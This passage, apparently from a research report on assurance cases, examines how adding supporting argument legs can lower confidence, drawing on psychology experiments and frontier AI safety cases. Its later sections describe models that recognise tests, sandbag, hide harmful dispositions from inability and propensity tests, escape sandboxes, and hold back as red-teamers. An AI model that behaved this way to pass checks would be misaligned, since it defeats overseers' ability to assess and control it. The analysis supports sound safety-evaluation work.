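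In their own small network, with its made-up inputs, an assessor is 99.49% confident that the system is correct after it passes a set of tests. If the assessor first establishes that the specification is testable, confidence after the tests is 99.85%. The additional evidence helps because it addresses a weakness that could affect both the system and the oracle.

However, the published results don't match the printed inputs. In the table, an incorrect system with a bad oracle passes its tests 30% of the time, but the results correspond to about 86%. With 30%, the two figures would be 99.79% and 99.91%, so the check on the specification would still help. The network is also a poor test of whether a proof could cause a large fall, because it classes every system as correct or incorrect. It therefore has no imperfect systems that still meet the target, which are the ones a proof removes in the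 central case.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that estimating the inputs is useful even when the values are unrealistic, because it forces assessors to think about how the claims depend on one another. Graydon and Holloway, however, found no trustworthy source for the necessary figures and no strong evidence that any of the techniques gives reliable results in practice.

They did not count Littlewood and Wright's model among the twelve techniques, because nobody proposed it as a general way to assess safety arguments. Doubts about its inputs matter less, since one coherent set of beliefs is enough to show that a fall is possible. But without realistic inputs, nobody can say how often a fall would occur.

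Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different analysts reach similar results from the same argument. The less extreme assessor's beliefs suggest that they might not. If two analysts agreed on everything else, but one expected 10% of systems to be perfect and the other expected 30%, they would disagree about whether a successful proof made the system more or less trustworthy.

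## Experiments on how people react to additional supporting evidence

People sometimes lose confidence in a claim after receiving evidence that supports it. Psychologists have shown this with students and online volunteers, mostly by comparing people who saw one weak item with people who saw none. In the experiment most like adding a second argument leg, people saw a weak argument after a strong one, and their confidence went up.

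None of these experiments used safety assessors, but they help separate two reasons why confidence might fall. People may combine evidence badly, or they may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from someone's choice to show them this evidence and not something better.

### Dilution and averaging

In the dilution effect, people make less extreme predictions when they receive irrelevant information alongside relevant information, although by Bayes' rule the irrelevant information should not change their predictions. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported the effect in 1981 for predictions about how a person would behave.

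The usual explanation is that people average pieces of evidence when they should accumulate them. Suppose an assessor starts at 50% confidence in a claim. One leg alone would justify 90%, and a second, independent leg alone would justify 70%. Their likelihood ratios are 9 and 7/3, so together they give odds of 21 to 1, or about 95%. An assessor who averaged 90% and 70% would end at 80%.

Later work casts doubt on this explanation. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, ran two experiments and concluded that the irrelevant details in the original study had made the person seem less typical of his or her group. As their title indicates, different details can eliminate or reverse the effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* found dilution in judgments of a product, but attributes it partly to the everyday conversational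 rule that whatever someone tells you is relevant. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* used simple perceptual stimuli and asked participants for likelihood ratios, and it also points to inference as the explanation.

Dilution is an effect of irrelevant information, so it applies only indirectly to a second leg, which is relevant. But if people did average the evidence, a weaker second leg would lower their confidence, as averaging fusion does in subjective logic.

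### Weak evidence compared with no evidence

The weak evidence effect is more relevant, because here the added item does support the claim. In 2011, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, then psychologists at Brown University, reported five experiments on it. The forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* describes one in which people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of US cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Some first read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers of such cars a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who had not read about the bill, although a separate group rated the bill as evidence in favour.

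*The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes another experiment, conducted with 98 participants about a month before the 2010 mid-term elections. Some participants read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in the state. This favourable news made people less willing to gamble on the outcome.

Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that people focus too much on the weak item and consider fewer other facts when deciding. Someone asked about electric cars without any prompting might think of fuel prices and better batteries, but after reading about a $250 credit, they may think mainly about whether $250 is enough. If this is right, the drop in confidence is a mistake, since the credit does not make the other causes weaker.

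One reader of the forum post objected that a rational listener should also consider why someone reported this particular evidence. For example, a listener told about a weak tax credit might infer that Congress had done nothing more substantial. Fernbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection and concluded from their second experiment that such inferences did not explain their results.

The car and election experiments compared one weak item of evidence with no evidence at all. An assessor who receives a second leg already has the first one, which may be strong. A weak item may not make an assessor overlook a long record of successful tests the way it makes people overlook causes nobody has mentioned.

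### Faint praise after a strong argument

In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested a weak argument that came after a strong one. They gave 95 students at Cardiff University a fictional application from a boy called James to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, then read a reference and rated him again.

The weak argument was that James was punctual and always tried to look smart. One group read only this argument, from the teacher who had taught him maths throughout his A-level course. A second group read the same words from a tutor who met him once a term. In the third group's version, the maths teacher first described James as sharp, clever and good at analysing proofs, then added the weak argument.

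| Source and argument | Effect of the weak argument on ratings | Size, in standard deviations of the individual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maths teacher, weak only | fell | 0.52 |
| Tutor, weak only | no reliable change | 0.14 |
| Maths teacher, strong then weak | rose | 0.53 |

(The sizes follow from the published test statistics.)

Harris and colleagues explain the fall by what the teacher left out. He must know whether James is good at maths, and he presumably wants to help, so if James were good he would have mentioned it. Write *h* for "James is a good mathematician" and *n* for "the reference doesn't mention his ability". The silence counts against James when

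P(*n* | *h*) < P(*n* | not-*h*)

A tutor who barely knows James would be about equally likely to say nothing about his maths whether he was good or bad at it, so the reader can infer little from the tutor's silence. Once the teacher has praised James's maths, the reader has no such silence to interpret and can treat his punctuality as weak evidence in his favour.

The strong-then-weak group's results count against averaging. Its ratings had reached 77.5 after the strong argument, so averaging in the weak one, a remark about punctuality, should have lowered them. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that averaging often appears in more artificial tasks, such as guessing which of two bags some poker chips came from. They suggest that in a familiar setting people can easily tell whether a piece of evidence supports or opposes a hypothesis. In 1987, Lopes reduced averaging by making people label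 each item as for or against the hypothesis before they updated. An assessor could easily adopt this habit.

The rest of the evidence for their explanation is weaker. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was significant only on a one-sided test. Harris and colleagues also asked the students for the probabilities in the inequality, and none of the four whose answers violated it showed the effect. But the other 58 satisfied it, including most of those who had read the tutor's reference, even though that group showed no reliable fall. Predictions calculated from each student's own probabilities correlated with the actual ratings at 0.43, which is respectable for a model with no adjustable parameters but leaves most of the variation unexplained. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) also explains the effect as an inference from critical missing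 evidence.

### Evidence from an open advocate

In 2002, McKenzie, Lee and Chen studied people who heard both sides of a legal or personal dispute. A case in favour of one side sometimes lowered confidence in that side. They proposed that people compare a case with a "minimum acceptable strength", which is higher than neutral because people know that each side picks its own evidence. A case that falls short suggests that the side has nothing better. The standard also rises after a strong case from the opponent. However, the second case in this study argued against the first, so it did not test the effect of adding a second leg.

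Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, directly tested whether the effect depends on what people expect of an advocate. In their preregistered game, two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but the judge cannot. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant may show the judge one stick.

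The 723 participants whose data they analysed first said which stick they thought a contestant would show. Then they played the judge. Some saw a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", or a 4-inch stick from the one arguing for "shorter", both of which are only weak evidence. On a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant's side, the results were:

- Participants who expected contestants to show their strongest stick (67% of the sample) averaged 34.7.
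- Participants who did not expect this (33%) averaged 50.1.

The weak stick backfired only for people who expected the best available evidence. A calculation shows why their reaction was sensible. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9. Before any stick is shown, the probability that the average is above 5 inches is about 47%. A 6-inch stick chosen at random raises this to 54%. But if the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four are all 6 inches or shorter, and the probability drops to about 3%. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but by much less, perhaps because they were unsure how contestants would choose.

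Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations and did not manipulate them, so the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how carefully they were thinking. Their model also performed only slightly better than a version of McKenzie's. It scored −16.4 against −13.3 on a measure where lower is better, and each score has a standard error of more than 9. The 15-point gap between the two groups is better evidence than this comparison.

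These results don't necessarily conflict with Fernbach's. Barnett and colleagues accept that several mechanisms can produce a weak evidence effect. The contestants in their game were openly trying to win, while a sentence in a questionnaire about electric cars has no obvious advocate.

### A developer who chooses the second leg

The same reasoning applies to a developer who decides which argument legs a regulator sees. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator is 90% confident in a system after successful tests. The regulator knows that the developer has since attempted both a proof and a code review, and will present only the strongest one that succeeded. For a system that has passed the tests:

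- The proof succeeds with probability 80% if the system is safe and 10% if it is unsafe.
- The review succeeds with probability 90% if the system is safe and 60% if it is unsafe.
- The two results are independent of each other, given whether the system is safe.

The supportive review has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so taken at face value it would raise confidence from 90% to 93%. But the developer presents it only if the proof has failed. The probability of a failed proof and a supportive review is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% for a safe system and 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% for an unsafe one.

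| The developer presents | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Regulator's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof | 80% | 10% | 98.6% |
| The review | 18% | 54% | 75% |
| Neither | 2% | 36% | 33% |

The regulator should therefore be less confident after seeing a successful review. The developer is still right to present it, because presenting nothing would look much worse.

The regulator may not know whether the developer attempted a proof, since proofs are expensive and many developers never try one. If the chance of an attempt is the same for safe and unsafe systems, the review lowers confidence only when the regulator puts that chance above about 45%. At 40%, the missing proof still counts slightly against the system, but the review's support outweighs it. So the inequality in the faint praise experiment is not quite enough to predict a fall in confidence, because it leaves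 out the support that the weak item provides by itself.

This differs from the effect Littlewood and Wright found. Here the review is still favourable evidence, and the whole drop in confidence comes from a failed proof that the developer did not disclose. A regulator who was told about the failure would also end at 75%. In Littlewood and Wright's central case, both legs have succeeded and no results are hidden, so asking the developer for missing results would not help.

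A regulator can ask what else the developer tried, or specify the argument legs in advance, as ONR does. If the developer had to present the review whether or not the proof succeeded, the regulator could accept the review without discounting it for selective reporting. Developers would still have some choice about which tests and analyses go into each leg.

### What this implies for safety assessors

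Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, reviews the problem of expert judgment in safety arguments but reports no experiment of his own. He notes that even people trained in probability make serious mistakes when they rely on judgment instead of explicit calculation. Some groups of experts are routinely good at handling uncertainty, but an assurance case rarely includes evidence that its own experts are among them.

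His experience suggests a bias in the opposite direction to dilution. He writes that people who have a lot of evidence about a system find it hard to accept that a case built on all of it may be no stronger than one built on part of it. An organisation that has paid for evidence also wants a return on it. An assessor with this bias would raise their confidence after a successful proof even when their own beliefs implied that they should lower it. None of the experiments above tested for this mistake.

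Some results from students and volunteers are more likely than others to apply to safety assessors. Fernbach's participants had to answer quickly, while assessors may have months and can ask questions. Fernbach thought that weak evidence probably affects slower decisions too, but Sloman, in Medical Xpress' *No news is better news* (2011), said that people can be good researchers if they have enough incentive. Assessors are more likely to draw inferences from an advocate's choice of evidence, because this reasoning is sound whenever a well-informed developer selects the evidence, and assessors usually know that developers want approval. The size of this effect among assessors is unknown.

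Answering Littlewood and Wright's question about real experts would require a different experiment. Assessors would state their confidence after a successful test and again after a successful proof. Some would be told that the specification and the oracle came from the same document. They would all also estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires, as Harris's students did. The researchers could then tell whether a rise or fall in an assessor's confidence was consistent with the assessor's own beliefs or was a mistake.

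## How stacked inability, safeguard and propensity arguments could lower confidence

Most arguments that a frontier AI model is safe take one of three forms: the model is unable to cause serious harm, safeguards would stop it, or it is not disposed to cause harm. Any one would be enough if it were right, so a developer can stack them as separate legs supporting one claim. But a dangerous model that hid both its abilities and its intentions during testing could pass the tests for the inability and propensity legs. In a simple invented example, a perfect record on the second leg lowers an assessor's confidence from 98% to 83%.

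### The three kinds of leg

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar division and explained it with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). A fourth kind of argument, deference, relies on the word of a credible AI adviser. A control argument is a safeguard leg, and a trustworthiness argument is a propensity leg.

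The cyber misuse argument described earlier is an inability leg. Google DeepMind published another in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes its structure. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

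A safeguard leg is the argument that measures around the model would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of causing it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots working alongside people. One leg is that checks on the code would catch sabotage before it reached a robot. Another is that physical controls on the robot would prevent injuries if bad code got through.

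A propensity leg is the argument that the model is not disposed to cause the harm even where it could. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, built with Apollo Research, that measured how often models withheld or distorted task-relevant information. If a model almost never did so, its developer could argue that the model is not inclined to deceive people.

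Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues still use this division, calling the three kinds inability, control and alignment. They also cite British guidance on malicious employees that says harmful behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. Each kind of leg tries to rule out one of these, which would be enough to prevent the behaviour. The legs therefore differ from the subclaims that Barrett and colleagues multiplied in their cyber misuse example, where the developer needed all of them.

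### Why developers stack them

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, which had relatively well-established methods, and later ones to need other arguments as models gained dangerous capabilities. During this change, a developer is likely to keep a weakening inability leg and add newer legs. The RobotCorp draft does this, with DeepMind's inability argument as one of three legs.

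OpenAI combines similar kinds of evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The accompanying guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit harm.

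This reasoning holds for the layers themselves, as it does for redundant shutdown channels, but it need not hold for evidence that the layers work. Even so, Clymer and colleagues' rating scale includes a grade for arguments that can reduce risk to an acceptable level when combined with others of similar strength. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* likewise says its three ways of measuring alignment give stronger evidence together than any one alone. Both expectations will often be right, but they depend on what the arguments have in common.

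### What each pair has in common

For each pair of legs, there is an assumption whose failure could let both succeed when the claim is false.

| Pair | Shared assumption | How both could succeed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Inability and safeguard | Testers bring out what the model can really do | A weak team sees little ability and finds no flaw in the safeguards |
| Inability and propensity | The model behaves under test as it would elsewhere | A model that recognises tests hides its abilities and behaves well |
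| Safeguard and propensity | Test conditions resemble real use | Short, simple tests miss problems that appear in longer tasks |

The first pair depends on elicitation, the testers' efforts to draw out a model's full abilities through prompts, tools and further training. Clymer and colleagues say that a control argument reuses the structure of an inability argument. Both need a red team, a group that looks for ways the system could cause harm, and both assume that this team is about as good at finding them as malicious users or the model itself. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that this assumption becomes hard to justify once a model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts.

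Inability and safeguard arguments can also overlap if the inability claim, as worded, assumes human oversight. DeepMind's inability argument assumed that people would oversee the model in use, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that it was really a control case. A developer who added a safeguard leg based on the same oversight would be relying on that oversight twice.

The second pair depends on the model not adjusting its behaviour to the test. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperform on a capability test (sandbagging). According to the external reviewers, DeepMind did not show that sandbagging was absent. They also point out that tests measure behaviour, while an inability claim is about the capabilities a model has, so a low score could come from a model that cannot do the task or from one that can but did not. However,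 evaluation awareness does not always make a model look better, since OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

For the third pair, Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. If a developer tests both the safeguards and the model's conduct only in this way, good results for both could have the same cause.

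### An example with four kinds of model

The figures below are invented. The claim that a model will not cause serious harm is true of the first two kinds of model. Within each kind, the results of the two tests are independent.

| Kind of model | Share of models | Passes inability test | Spotless in propensity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable, ordinary | 70% | 90% | 5% |
| Capable, well-disposed | 19% | 5% | 60% |
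| Capable, harmful, open about it | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Capable, harmful, conceals it under test | 1% | 80% | 95% |

An ordinary incapable model rarely gets a spotless record on a propensity test because it has small faults, such as sometimes claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't. A concealing model usually recognises both the capability test and the propensity test, so it underperforms on the first and behaves perfectly on the second. The inability and propensity arguments therefore both fail for this model.

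Out of 100,000 models in these proportions, the numbers that pass are:

| Kind of model | At the start | Pass inability | Pass propensity | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable, ordinary | 70,000 | 63,000 | 3,500 | 3,150 |
| Capable, well-disposed | 19,000 | 950 | 11,400 | 570 |
| Harmful, open | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| Harmful, concealing | 1,000 | 800 | 950 | 760 |
| **Confidence in the claim** | **89%** | **98.0%** | **93.4%** | **82.9%** |

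Each leg alone raises confidence from its starting value of 89%, the inability leg to 98.0% and the propensity leg to 93.4%. Adding the other leg then lowers it to 82.9% in either order, so an assessor who saw both succeed should be less confident than one who had seen no evidence. In Littlewood and Wright's central case, by contrast, confidence after both legs stayed well above its starting value.

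The inability test removes 95% of the openly harmful models but only 20% of the concealing ones, so the concealing models' share of the harmful models rises from 9% to 62%. Among the models that pass the test, 59% of the harmful ones have a spotless record, compared with 6% of the harmless ones. By the general condition for a fall, a spotless record therefore counts against the claim by about 10 to 1. Before the inability test, it counted in favour by about 1.8 to 1.

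Like the proof in the central case, the propensity test removes most of the safe systems, which here are harmless models with small faults.

### What would reverse the fall

The propensity leg would raise confidence if ordinary incapable models had spotless records more than about 59% of the time, instead of the assumed 5%. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | After inability | After both |
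|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 82.9% |
| Ordinary incapable models are spotless 80% of the time | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Only 0.1% of models conceal, and the other 0.9% are openly harmful | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Concealing models pass the inability test 10% of the time | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Concealing models are spotless 5% of the time | 98.0% | 98.8% |

If concealment were ten times rarer, adding the propensity leg would lower confidence much less, but it would still lower it. With the other figures unchanged, the leg raises confidence only when fewer than about one model in 2,700 conceals.

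In the example, a spotless propensity record still slightly lowers confidence when the inability test is better, but confidence after both legs is much higher than before, so the better test is worth doing. Clymer and colleagues suggest looking for hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further on examples of people doing the task. If the model learns the task quickly, its earlier low score was misleading. They warn that fine-tuning can miss an ability, for instance because there are too few examples or because an advanced model resists the training.

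The last row changes the propensity test itself. A clean result on that test would raise confidence if a concealing model would get one less than about 9% of the time.

There is not yet a sound basis for estimating what share of models conceal. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relayed an Axios report that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers. The Axios report relied on unnamed sources and gave no rate. It makes the fourth kind of model harder to dismiss, but does not show that those unreleased models would also hide their abilities and behave perfectly under test.

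### Whether harmless models usually misbehave

The 5% may be the most important figure in the example, because a spotless record is little cause for suspicion if most harmless models would have one.

Some evidence suggests that small faults are normal. In its tests with Apollo Research, OpenAI found such withholding or distortion, which it calls covert actions, in models from three developers. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and o4-mini 8.7%. If a propensity test had 20 scenarios, each with the same independent chance of a covert action, o3 would take none about 6% of the time and o4-mini about 16%, both far below 59%.

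But OpenAI then trained versions of these models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. The rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. On the same assumptions, the trained models would produce a clean result in 20 scenarios more than 90% of the time. A developer that used this training would have good reason to expect a clean result from a harmless model.

A spotless record is also less likely in a longer test. A model with a 0.4% rate would have about a 59% chance of a spotless record in 130 scenarios, but only a 2% chance in 1,000. A spotless record in a very long test could therefore be suspicious even for a well-trained model, much as agreement among many witnesses was in the identity parade. These calculations probably understate how often spotless records occur, because a model's faults are likely to cluster in similar scenarios.

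The low rates after training are also ambiguous. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results. If so, part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests, and they would behave worse in real use than in testing. The models also don't exactly match the incapable models in the example, since nobody sorted them by whether they could cause serious harm.

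So the 5% pass rate is reasonable for a long test in which any small deception counts, given to a model without special training. It is much too low for a short test of a well-trained model, or for one that counts only serious misconduct. A developer can set the pass mark so that a few minor faults do not count as a failure. If 90% of ordinary incapable models then passed, confidence after both legs would be 98.7%, slightly higher than after the inability test alone. The gain is small because concealing models would still pass.

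An assessor can also ask whether a few minor faults would be reassuring. In the original example, confidence rises to 99.1% if a model passes the inability test and then has a blemished record, because concealing models rarely have one. But this figure averages over every kind of blemish, and an actual attempt at sabotage would still be alarming.

### Red teams that find nothing

A developer often supports a safeguard leg by having a red team attack the safeguards. If the team finds no weakness, the safeguards may be strong or the team may be unskilled. An unskilled team would also be bad at eliciting the model's abilities, which would undermine the inability result.

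In another invented example, a single team tests both the model's abilities and its safeguards. The claim is false only if the model is capable of serious harm and its safeguards have a serious flaw. An assessor believes the following:

- 60% of models are incapable of serious harm.
- 80% of safeguards have a serious flaw.
- 10% of teams are weak.
- These three things are independent of one another.
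- An incapable model always passes the inability test. A capable one passes 5% of the time with a strong team and 90% with a weak one.
- A team never reports a flaw in sound safeguards. When there is a flaw, a strong team misses it 10% of the time and a weak team 95%.

| Successes so far | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the team is weak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 10% |
| Inability test only | 93.4% | 15% |
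| Safeguard test only | 83.0% | 28% |
| Both | 88.4% | 37% |

Both legs support the safety claim, but adding the safeguard result to the inability result lowers confidence by five percentage points. The assessor expects most safeguards to have a flaw, so a report of no flaws lowers the assessor's trust in the team. If the assessor expected only half of safeguards to have a flaw, confidence would be about 96% with or without the safeguard test.

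Suppose a separate team tests the safeguards, with the same 10% chance of being weak, regardless of whether the first team is weak. Confidence after both successes is then 96.5%. The separate team is no more skilled on average, and its result alone gives the same confidence as before. Using a separate team helps because a weak first team no longer implies a weak second one.

Two teams with different members may still share methods, tools or training, which reduces the benefit of using both. A developer can test a team by asking it to examine safeguards with a flaw the developer already knows about. If the team often misses that flaw, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none.

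The team may also consist of AI models. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the sandboxes that contain models during training. These models may find weaknesses that people would miss. But if they held back when they recognised the exercise, the sandbox would look more secure than it is. If they also held back in capability tests, the inability leg would succeed for the same reason. Attacks by human experts, or by models from another developer, would be less likely to share that problem.

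### Choosing a second leg

A safety case author can first describe the shared failure case concretely, for example "the model is capable and harmful, and recognises our tests". The author can then estimate how likely each leg is to succeed in that case, and how likely if the model is harmless. Both estimates for the second leg should be for models that have already passed the first.

These estimates will be rough. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case asked whether each body of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They published verbal grades rather than numbers because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They rated the tests as moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Verbal grades may also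 be enough for someone writing a safety case, who mainly needs to judge whether harmful or harmless models would be more likely to pass the second leg.

In the RobotCorp draft, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues include such concerns among 18 defeaters, meaning doubts that could undermine a claim. One is that four properties in the safeguard argument are together sufficient only if they share no failure mode. Another is that DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness support two separate claims but use the same method. Barrett and colleagues rate both defeaters as serious and leave them unresolved.

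A third concern is that a model might recognise the tests and change its behaviour. They consider this serious for the inability leg but think it doesn't apply to the safeguard legs. This seems right for physical controls on a robot, which work the same way whatever the model recognises. It is less clear for code checks, because if engineers measured them by asking the model to attempt sabotage, a model that recognised the exercise could make the checks look more effective than they are.

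They expect to remove the inability leg from future versions because they consider DeepMind's argument flawed and keeping it makes the case inconsistent. Removing a weak argument is reasonable, but the author should still report the test results behind it to avoid misleading a regulator.

A developer can sometimes measure how a leg performs in a known failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity to its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

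This is useful evidence because it tests the monitoring when the safety claim is known to be false. But it is a single incident that OpenAI already knew about, and recorded agents cannot react to new monitors. Kumari reports that OpenAI has also used simulated incidents in which advanced agents try to evade or disable the monitoring. These are closer to the example of the concealing model.

The best second leg may look weaker when judged alone. Suppose an inspection of the model's internal activity replaces the propensity test in the four-model example. The inspection clears 70% of harmless models, 60% of openly harmful ones and 20% of concealing ones. These figures are also invented, and the example leaves open whether any current inspection could achieve the last one. By itself, a clear inspection raises confidence from 89% to only 91%, compared with 93.4% for a spotless propensity record.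 After the inability test, however, it raises confidence from 98.0% to 99.0%, because most of the remaining harmful models are concealing ones, which the inspection usually catches.

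## What tests of AI models show about the assumptions the legs share

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 show that frontier AI models often recognise when they are being tested, and that skilled auditors can miss deliberate underperformance. Both findings make it more plausible that a harmful model could pass both an inability test and a propensity test. But these studies mostly measure one assumption at a time, and an assessor combining two legs needs to know how often a harmful model would pass both tests.

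### How often models recognise tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models continued 54,218 coding tasks taken from the work of OpenAI's own staff, while an AI tool simulated the responses they would have received. OpenAI found evaluation awareness in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. The rate was 0.76% in the original runs, which were real work, so models sometimes show evaluation awareness when there is no test.

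The rate is much higher in more artificial settings. Apollo Research tested Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. Astra expressed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

A model may also recognise a test without writing about it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore also examines their internal activity. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more for several models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking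 behavior* (2026) gives results from another of Anthropic's tests, in which models faced more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the scenarios could not be solved inside the sandbox.

| Model | Awareness shaped a choice | Used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

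Growing awareness probably doesn't explain most of the fall in escapes. Awareness rose and escapes fell from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, as one would expect if the models were learning to behave well when tested, but almost all of the fall had already happened by Opus 5.5, whose awareness score is nearly the same as Mythos 5.1's. The comparison is loose because the two columns come from different tests. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the models' behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

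A harmful model can recognise many of its tests and still be unlikely to pass them all. Suppose it faces 20 independent scenarios and misbehaves whenever it does not recognise the test. If it recognises half of them, its chance of a spotless record is about one in a million. It would have to recognise about 89% to reach the 9% chance at which a spotless record stops being reassuring in the earlier four-model example.

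But a harmful model might misbehave only rarely. If it misbehaved on one in ten of the opportunities it did not recognise as tests, and recognised half of the tests, it would have a 36% chance of a spotless record. If it never recognised a test, the chance would still be 12%. So an assessor needs to know both how often a harmful model would misbehave and how often it would recognise a test. The scenarios in a real test also resemble one another, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise others, which makes the chance of a spotless record higher than these figures.

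### Experiments that suppress recognition

Anthropic has tried to measure how awareness of being tested affects behaviour by suppressing the internal features associated with that awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had openly recognised tests about 13% of the time. With the features suppressed, the model expressed much less awareness and in some cases misbehaved more often. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness accounted for part of the improvement over them but not all of it.

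Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. If so, a propensity test can give too favourable a result even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone. The case in which stacked arguments fail together therefore includes more than models that scheme to hide their aims.

The effect also varies by behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. On this evidence, an assessor should discount a good result on misuse more than a good result on deception, though suppressing internal features might also affect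 a model's behaviour in other ways.

OpenAI used a simpler check for Astra, which received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in the simulated coding tasks. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had expressed awareness, the gap was about 57%, so expressed awareness does not explain it. The check cannot exclude tasks in which a model was aware but did not say so in its chain of thought. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always express its awareness.

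Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and Astra sometimes attacked simulated open-source software projects outside the exercise's scope. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was, the results would be weaker evidence that it would attack real projects.

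None of the models in these experiments is known to be harmful. The results suggest how much awareness improves an ordinary model's record, which helps estimate how often safe models pass. To estimate how often harmful models pass, which is the other half of the likelihood ratio, researchers need models they know to be harmful.

### Models built or told to underperform

Tests on deliberately flawed models are the most relevant evidence for this problem because they estimate how often an unsafe model passes. Measuring this rate requires knowing which models are unsafe, and researchers know this when they created the flaw themselves.

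Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team build five models and another team audit them. Two of the models deliberately underperformed on some capability tests, and three were benign but had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity.

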